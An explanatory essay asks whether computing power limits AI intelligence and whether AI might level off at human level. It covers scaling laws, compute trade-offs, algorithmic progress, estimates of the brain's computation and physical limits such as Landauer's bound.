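# Does computing power limit intelligence, and could AI stop at human level?

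## What would it mean for computing power to limit intelligence, or for AI to stop at human level?

Current artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data. Training and running it both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. For more than a decade, the companies that build these systems have used more computing power on them every year, and the systems have grown more capable. Some people expect progress to stall when chips, electricity or money run short. Some expect AI to level off near the ability of the people whose writing it learned from, and others see no reason for it to stop there. The question also matters to economists, because a machine that matches workers but never surpasses them could affect wages differently from one that surpasses every worker.

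In *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts the intelligence of many AI systems working together. A reader who is thinking of a single system, or who means something different by "human", could reject this claim without disputing any facts.

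### Computing power

Researchers call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the compute a developer uses once, to build a model. A language model consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns by predicting text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The online tutorial *Compute loss surface* derives a common rule of thumb that each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eight thousand times as much.

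Inference compute is the compute needed to use a model after training. Inference doesn't correct the model, so it takes only two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the small model above needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, one three-billionth of the compute used to train it. But people ask popular models a great many questions, and Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* notes that total inference compute over a model's lifetime often far exceeds its training compute.

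Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, within limits. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses more inference compute and tends to improve the answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a given score using roughly 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, about fourteen times as many. Scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens.

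Effective compute folds better algorithms into the count. If a new training method gets the old result with a third of the arithmetic, then 10²⁴ real operations count as 3 × 10²⁴ effective ones. For a sense of what this means in money, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told a story on the podcast episode AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). The programmer Andrej Karpathy had just built an equivalent of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for about $700; he guessed that the original had cost around $100,000. (Cheaper chips presumably explain part of the drop, so it overstates what algorithms did.)

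No single exchange rate between algorithms and chips holds at every scale, because some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements: a new model architecture called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

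### Intelligence as performance across many tasks

Intelligence has no agreed unit. One approach treats it as how well a system does across many different tasks, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extend this to every environment that a computer program could describe. In each environment, an agent (anything that observes and acts) can collect rewards, with the total capped at 1. Its Legg-Hutter score is the sum of the total rewards it can expect across all these environments, weighted so that simpler environments count for more. An environment's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

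Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. Nine times in ten, this program takes the action that looks best from the table, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere.

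Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weighting. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The position of "human level" is therefore unknown on the most general scale anyone has proposed. Genewein and colleagues use the score only loosely, to support the idea that ability forms a wide continuum.

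More practical tests stick to human abilities, but a single overall score can be very misleading. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and gives ten areas of ability ten points each, with 100 representing a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system slightly more than half as able as an adult in every area would also score 57, despite having very different strengths and weaknesses.

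Researchers call such uneven profiles jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two scores, 0.49, suggests that the model is mildly better than people, which does not describe its performance on either test. The mean also mixes two baselines, experts for one task and people in general for the other. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on the puzzles, so weaknesses can disappear within one generation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if users cannot tell where it will fail.

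None of this rules out large overall gaps. Humans far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, as *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* points out. That article is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence.

### Human level

The phrase can refer to the median person, the best expert, or a large organisation of experts. These are very far apart.

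Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. To check for this, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to a machine and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then work out what share of the people the machine beats on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten has matched at least half the sample in each.

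They also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, and warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The warning matters because in a country of 50 million adults, half a million people are at or above the 99th percentile of any given ability, including the best expert. Genewein and colleagues place a system with expert ability across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, but don't give it a separate name.

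They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem.

Suppose AI comes to equal the best human expert in every field and then never improves. It has stopped at human level if we compare it with the best expert, but not if we compare it with the median person, whom it surpassed long before it stopped. If we compare it with an organisation, the answer depends on whether thousands of copies can work together as well as thousands of experts do. This is why the condition about AI systems working together matters so much to the DeepMind forecast.

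Existing systems raise the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements a proof about the equations of fluid flow that most mathematicians could not produce. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models, although ordinary people learn continually all day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows how this unevenness undermines a claim that AGI has arrived because a system equals a well-educated adult. The systems of 2025 fail that comparison when the test requires them to match the adult across the whole range of abilities.

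### Ceilings, slowdowns and the number of copies

A ceiling is a level of ability that further inputs do not raise. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling because a player who never makes a mistake cannot be beaten, and even a supercomputer could not play better.

Slower progress is different from a ceiling, though the two can look identical for a few years. Suppose each step up in ability takes ten times the compute of the step before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the pace that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI climbs one step a year. If growth slows to tenfold a decade, each step takes a decade. AI would still eventually reach any level, but a person halfway through a career might reasonably treat the slowdown as a ceiling.

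Computing power also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A developer can duplicate a trained model exactly, including whatever it has stored in memory, but every running copy needs chips. The 10-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 10¹² operations a second to produce 50 tokens a second, so a data centre that delivers 10¹⁸ useful operations a second can run a million copies at that speed. The computation needed per token rises in proportion to the size of the model, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, so the same data centre can run only ten thousand copies of a model a hundred times larger.

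Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* assumes that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output. Adding copies doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues stress, although a large group may be able to do things that one copy could not. Chips for running copies may already be getting scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers a shortage likely in the near future, along with higher prices for access to the best models. A shortage would limit how much work AI does, even if there were no limit on how capable AI could become.

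A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output no matter how much of the other inputs one adds. It is easy to mistake for a ceiling. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flattened as models used more tokens, but models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, so the scarce input was training compute.

### How easily one input replaces another

The harm from a shortage depends on how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). For example, when cooks' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting kitchen machines, a restaurant owner shifts towards machines. If the number of machines per cook rises by about 20%, σ is 2. If it rises by 5%, σ is 0.5.

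Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A machine that chops vegetables is a substitute for a cook, because it does much the same work. Ovens are complements to a cook, because someone has to fill and watch them. A kitchen with one cook and forty ovens therefore serves few more dinners than a kitchen with one cook and four. When inputs are complements, a shortage of either one limits how much the other can add.

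The standard formula that keeps σ constant goes by the name CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is output, L is labour (the cooks), K is capital (the machines), and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets labour's weight. The exponent ρ (rho) determines σ. A ρ of 0.5 gives a σ of 2, and a ρ of −1 gives a σ of 0.5. The formula would divide by zero at ρ = 0, so economists use its limit as ρ approaches 0, L^a × K^(1−a), for which σ is 1.

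Suppose a is one half and the kitchen starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. The owner keeps adding machines but never hires another cook.

| σ | Output with 10 times the machines | With 100 times | With unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | grows without limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | never exceeds 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |

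When σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of machines would only double the number of dinners. To make more than that, the owner needs another cook and will pay a lot for one.

### What limits AI and what people earn

Employers still need people for cognitive work that AI cannot do, or cannot do cheaply enough. Genewein and colleagues expect that if many such tasks remain, they would become economic bottlenecks and attract more effort to automate them. If AI stopped at the level of the median person, specialists would keep the work that AI could not do. If it stopped at the level of the best expert, it would be able to do any purely cognitive job, and a worker's pay could come to depend on the cost of running another copy of the AI, and therefore on the supply of chips and electricity. Test scores alone will not show which jobs would be automated first, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that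 their measure does not directly predict automation. Predicting it also requires knowing how scarce compute is and how well it can substitute for human labor.

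## How much does intelligence depend on computation?

A model trained with more compute predicts text with fewer errors, and researchers can often calculate in advance how many fewer. Developers keep paying for larger training runs because they can forecast this improvement. Much of the disagreement about the limits of AI is over how much more intelligent a model becomes as its prediction errors fall.

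### How error falls as compute grows

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, averaged over a large amount of text. Some of this error can never go away, since nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard relationship as

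L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. The loss above the floor, called reducible error, falls as a power of compute. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. If a model has a loss of 2.9 and the floor is 1.9, its loss drops to 2.79. The typical probability it gives the right token rises only from 5.5% to 6.1%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

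The figure of 0.05 dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how loss fell across language models of many sizes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists their exponents as 0.050 for compute, 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. Later measurements came out steeper. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found 0.093 in their own experiments and cite 0.154 from a DeepMind study of 2022. Small differences in the exponent have large effects:

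| Exponent | Reducible error left after 10 times the compute | After 1,000 times | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 89% | 71% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 81% | 53% | about 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | 70% | 35% | about 90 times |

The experiments used different texts and split them into tokens differently, so their exponents aren't competing estimates of a single natural constant. The 2020 fit also described the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which makes its exponent smaller.

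The 2022 study also found that developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training compute, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data.

Researchers now treat scaling laws more cautiously. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a scaling law a local empirical model, since its slope can change from one range of compute to another. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict random walks, in which a point moves randomly around a graph, follow power laws nearly as clean as those for language, and sometimes cleaner. A random walk contains very little to understand, so a smooth curve alone doesn't show that understanding is growing. The paper also recommends dropping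 the Chinchilla formula, which has no strong theoretical basis and fits worse than ordinary regression methods.

The laws are still very useful for planning. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, they are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones. OpenAI reported doing this for GPT-4, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

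### From lower error to new abilities

Most tokens are easy to predict. A model learns early in training that "States" often follows "United", and further training improves that prediction by almost nothing. More of the remaining error is in harder predictions, such as the next step of a proof or the right variable in a program, so a small fall in average error can hide a large improvement in the predictions people care about. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, gives the example of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, where a model needs some grasp of the gene-centred view of evolution to predict how a passage continues.

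Mistakes also add up over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which an agent must get every step right and has the same probability p of success at each one. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A test of short questions would show this improvement as less than one percentage point, even though the agent could now do tasks ten times as long. Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes catch their own mistakes.

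Attempts to predict which abilities will appear at which loss have gone badly. In Patel's essay, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic extrapolates from scaling curves that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI has since generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has had the largest publicly estimated training run since September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred million times less than the sceptic's figure. The sceptic's estimate assumed that a model would imitate a whole manuscript well enough to pass for a human author, and reasoning towards a result presumably took less compute.

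The sceptic had a better point about loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Language models already did this better than people in 2023, when they were plainly less able than people at most jobs. Beating people at prediction therefore did not mean that the models had reached human level, and a limit on how low loss can go does not imply a limit on ability.

### Search and the bitter lesson

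The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known general argument for the importance of computation in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that these programs keep losing to general methods that can use more computation, chiefly search and learning, as happened in chess and Go.

Genewein and colleagues explain why this might apply to intelligence as a whole. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If intelligence is mostly search, more compute means more search and therefore more intelligence. But they add that brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems.

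A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines everything must do 35 times the work to look one move further ahead (counting each player's turn as a move). With a thousand times the compute, it can look about two moves further. Programmers have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that one of the players could avoid by choosing better earlier on. At best, this cuts the multiplier from 35 to about 6, so the same thousandfold increase adds nearly four moves. A network trained to estimate who is winning helps further, because the program no longer has to play out each line.

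Genewein and colleagues credit the breakthroughs to this kind of gain, namely better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, and quick estimates that replace long calculations. This departs from Sutton less than it may seem to, because learning was one of his two methods, and a network's ability to judge a chess position comes from compute used earlier. But it does mean that no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a fixed amount of intelligence. In theory, programs that approximate an ideal agent are guaranteed to improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal improvement.

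### Trading training for search

Board games allow a cleaner measurement, because strength is easy to score and training hundreds of players takes little compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. He based his agents on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to guide its search through a tree of possible continuations.

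Jones found that an agent with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of their games. He suggests a simple model in which each player draws strategies in proportion to its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins. In this model, a player with twice as many strategies as its opponent wins two games in three, and one with ten times as many wins ten in eleven. Playing strength, measured by the Elo ratings used in chess, rose with the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the rate was the same on every board size. Other researchers found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago.

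An agent can also get stronger without more training by searching more before it moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) puts the computation at about 4 million operations for each position searched, so the 64 positions per move that Jones used in training took around 260 million. Jones also found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute for search to play equally well.

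This surprised him, because search during a game had seemed to need so much less compute. His explanation was that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the agent for every position that might come up. The best balance between the two depends on how often the agent will play. Suppose a developer uses an amount of compute T for training and expects to use I for search over the agent's lifetime. Increasing training compute to 10T reduces search compute to I/15, but the total falls only if I is more than about 9.6 times T. For an agent that will play only a few exhibition games, the developer can use less compute overall by training it less and having it search more.

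Language models show a similar trade-off between compute used in training and compute used to answer. In the comparison on graduate-level science questions described earlier, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about fourteen times as many tokens. These models are usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the exchange rate in compute is more favourable than in Hex. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though it required much more compute per answer.

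This trade helps explain a lull in the growth of training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lull partly to a shortage of chips and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. A developer who can get the same improvement from longer reasoning has less need to build a giant model.

### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Forecasters usually count better algorithms as an input separate from compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists training compute as growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency as improving twofold to sixfold. If the two are separate, algorithms could keep improving after chips ran short, but the MIT experiments suggest that they may not be separate.

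An earlier study estimated that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM (the main kind of language network before the transformer), predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

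Then they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. If the trend continues to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, the early transformer is 352 times more efficient than the LSTM, and all the improvements together raise efficiency by a factor of 3,360. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress raised efficiency by a factor of about 20.

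*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the part of this progress that would have helped at any scale amounts to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. It also gives the MIT total as 6,930, so the headline figure is somewhat uncertain. On these figures, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. It could also make good ideas harder to spot, since an improvement that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small trial.

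Even the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a few parts of the network work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of such models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to transformers is zero.

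The result is tentative. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend from these experiments over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. They did not run experiments on training data or cover methods introduced after 2023. Genewein and colleagues instead interpret the history as many small improvements that add up.

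*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This was progress at a fixed, modest level of performance, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain any of it because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept that past progress depended on scale, but they point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because computers were getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, the same researchers would have looked for other algorithms.

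*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) measures progress by test scores. For the most capable models, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. The compute needed to reach a modest score, however, fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The study leaves out reasoning models, but like the MIT work, it finds that compute drove most of the progress at the frontier. The results differ for small models, possibly because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, which did not happen in the MIT experiments.

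### Compute and the length of tasks

Loss and test scores are weak evidence of whether an AI can carry out a long piece of work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

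They start from two assumptions. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute, with new ideas getting harder to find over time. After a while, the growth rates settle into this relationship:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, λ is the return to running more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are constants in the model, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

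Two quantities that both grew steadily for six years will fit a formula like this whether or not one drives the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute along roughly parallel straight lines, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation. The lines flattened slightly at the top. They suggest this may be because every Llama model was trained on the same body of text whatever its size, so the balance between parameters and data varied between models. Adjusting for that balance raised the share of variation explained to 95%. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right given that it comes from only two families.

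Under OpenAI's own projections, in which spending on compute grows more slowly from about 2028, the model predicts that an AI that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The model doesn't include researchers, human or artificial, as a separate input, so it assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. Progress has also been faster than the trend the model started from. By November 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public estimates of training compute show no matching acceleration, so something else, perhaps the new reasoning methods, must explain part of the faster progress.

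### The brain's computation

Some evidence from biology suggests that scale matters. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In rodents, larger brains add far fewer neurons for the same increase in size. This suggests that the human brain is a large version of a design that scales well. Patel compares the primate brain's advantage over the rodent brain to the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

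The brain also provides a rough estimate of how much computing power human-level thought needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He consulted more than thirty experts and gave the most weight to a method that counts the signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this would probably cover learning too, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

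Carlsmith checked the range in other ways. A program that sorts images into a thousand categories needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ a second at the speed of human vision. If matching a person would take a hundred times more, and the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He admits that these fractions are "very made-up". Scaling up from networks that imitate the retina gave as much as 10²⁰ FLOP/s. There is also a loose physical upper limit, because erasing information takes energy and the brain runs on only 20 watts. An ideal computer of the ordinary kind could do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on that power. Comparisons of how fast brains and computers move information gave estimates from 10¹⁴ or less to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

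Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. As he notes, the brain is one example of a machine that can think, so a better design might need less computation.

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 940 times as much. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the brain would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, which is still only about a ninth of the training total. Larger training runs may exist, since many of the newest leading models have no public estimate, according to Our World in Data.

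Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the largest AI experiment would use as much computation as a human brain does in childhood. He used a much higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which was the median of the estimates he had. Over eighteen years, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Carey expected developers to reach this total within three and a half years if the trend at the time continued. It took them eight, and GPT-6 Astra is the first model to have clearly passed it in the public estimates.

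If these estimates are even roughly right, whatever AI models still lack lies in their algorithms or data rather than in raw compute. Developers can already use hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of arithmetic on one model, yet models still have trouble with things people do easily, such as learning continually from experience.

### Why the comparison may mislead

A newborn's brain has a design that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years searching for, and the sum above leaves out that search. Carey estimates that simulating every nervous system on Earth for a billion years would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. No developer will ever get near that with present methods, but Carey doubts that anyone needs to, because human designers can supply most of the learning algorithm themselves. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have passed down much detailed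 knowledge. It could still have passed down a very good way of learning, and even a short learning algorithm may take a long time to find.

People also learn from far less data than language models do. Patel's sceptic complains that GPT-4 had read the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still reasoned poorly. Carl Shulman has offered one explanation based on the scaling laws, which imply that the most efficient training for a network as large as the brain would take millions of years of experience. Early humans died long before that, so evolution produced a large brain that was trained only briefly. On this account, brains use much more computation than language models on each piece of experience, a difference that a total in FLOP doesn't show.

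Arithmetic is also only part of a computer's work, because it must first fetch the numbers from memory. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and hardware, calculates that a graphics chip (GPU) of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. In the brain, a synapse both stores information and computes with it, so the information doesn't have to be fetched. By the rule of two operations per parameter, a trillion-parameter language model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, comfortably within Carlsmith's range for a brain. But at one byte per parameter, it must also read a trillion bytes from memory for every token, or 50 trillion bytes a second, which is about fifty times what a good gaming card can manage. Data centres get round this by serving many users with each reading of the memory, but that doesn't help one person running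 the model on one machine.

### Could human-level thought run on a gaming PC?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run, at human speed, an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He excludes the computation needed to train the AI and assumes that researchers have had a few years to make its algorithm efficient.

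The card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so Byrnes needs a figure for the brain near the low end of Carlsmith's range. He takes the lower estimate for the number of synapses and counts one operation per signal. He then argues that even this figure is too high, because it assumes that the computer has to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, someone who understood how the brain learns could program the chip to run that algorithm directly. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about a hundred, but says he isn't justifying the number.

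Memory is the harder part of Byrnes's case. If every synapse needed a byte, the brain would hold 100 trillion bytes, which the card would take 100 seconds to read once. Byrnes argued that an adult actually stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card can read 100 times a second. He later accepted that this estimate was shaky, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. His revised limit is 100 gigabytes, which would not fit in the card's own memory, but he has kept his odds about the same.

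Cannell objects that even if the brain's information can be squeezed into a small space, a computer would have to do extra work to use it in that form, so saving memory would take more compute. He estimates that training a human-level AI would take around a thousand GPUs, mainly for their memory. A reply to Byrnes's essay makes a related point about the card's speed. The card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment. A card running a brain-like algorithm might therefore reach only a small fraction of its advertised speed.

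The brain's efficiency is also in dispute. According to *Brain Efficiency*, if the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, hardware should still have room to improve roughly a million-fold. If the brain is close to the limit, cheap machines have much less room to beat it. In early 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, thousands of times more than the gaming card can do.

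Small models can now reach a modest level of ability with a tiny fraction of the compute it once took. This lends Byrnes some support, but it doesn't show that the same will happen at von Neumann's level. Byrnes worries most that the brain may rely on some principle that researchers will fail to find, and that they will use scale to make up for it. In that case, the first human-level AI could need thousands of times more hardware than a brain-like one, and that might remain true for years.

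## Do physics, complexity theory or unpredictability set a ceiling near human ability?

The human brain shows that 20 watts and a kilogram or so of tissue are enough for human-level thought, but not how much further thought could go. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, including the laws of physics, the difficulty of certain computations, gaps in knowledge and the time that experiments take. They add that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Almost everyone accepts that limits exist, but people disagree about how far above human ability they lie, and that distance varies enormously from one limit to the next.

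### Energy, matter and the speed of light

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that a computer must use at least kT ln 2 joules of energy to erase one bit, where T is its temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The upper limit mentioned earlier, about 7 × 10²¹ a second, is the number of bits that the brain's 20 watts could erase at this minimum energy.

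Erasures and operations are different units, so this figure can't go straight next to Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation. A chip passes each multiplication through a large number of logic gates, most of which throw information away. If one operation erases a thousand bits, 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 7,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought probably enough to match a brain, but only 70 times the top of his main range. If one operation erases ten thousand bits, both margins shrink tenfold. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.)

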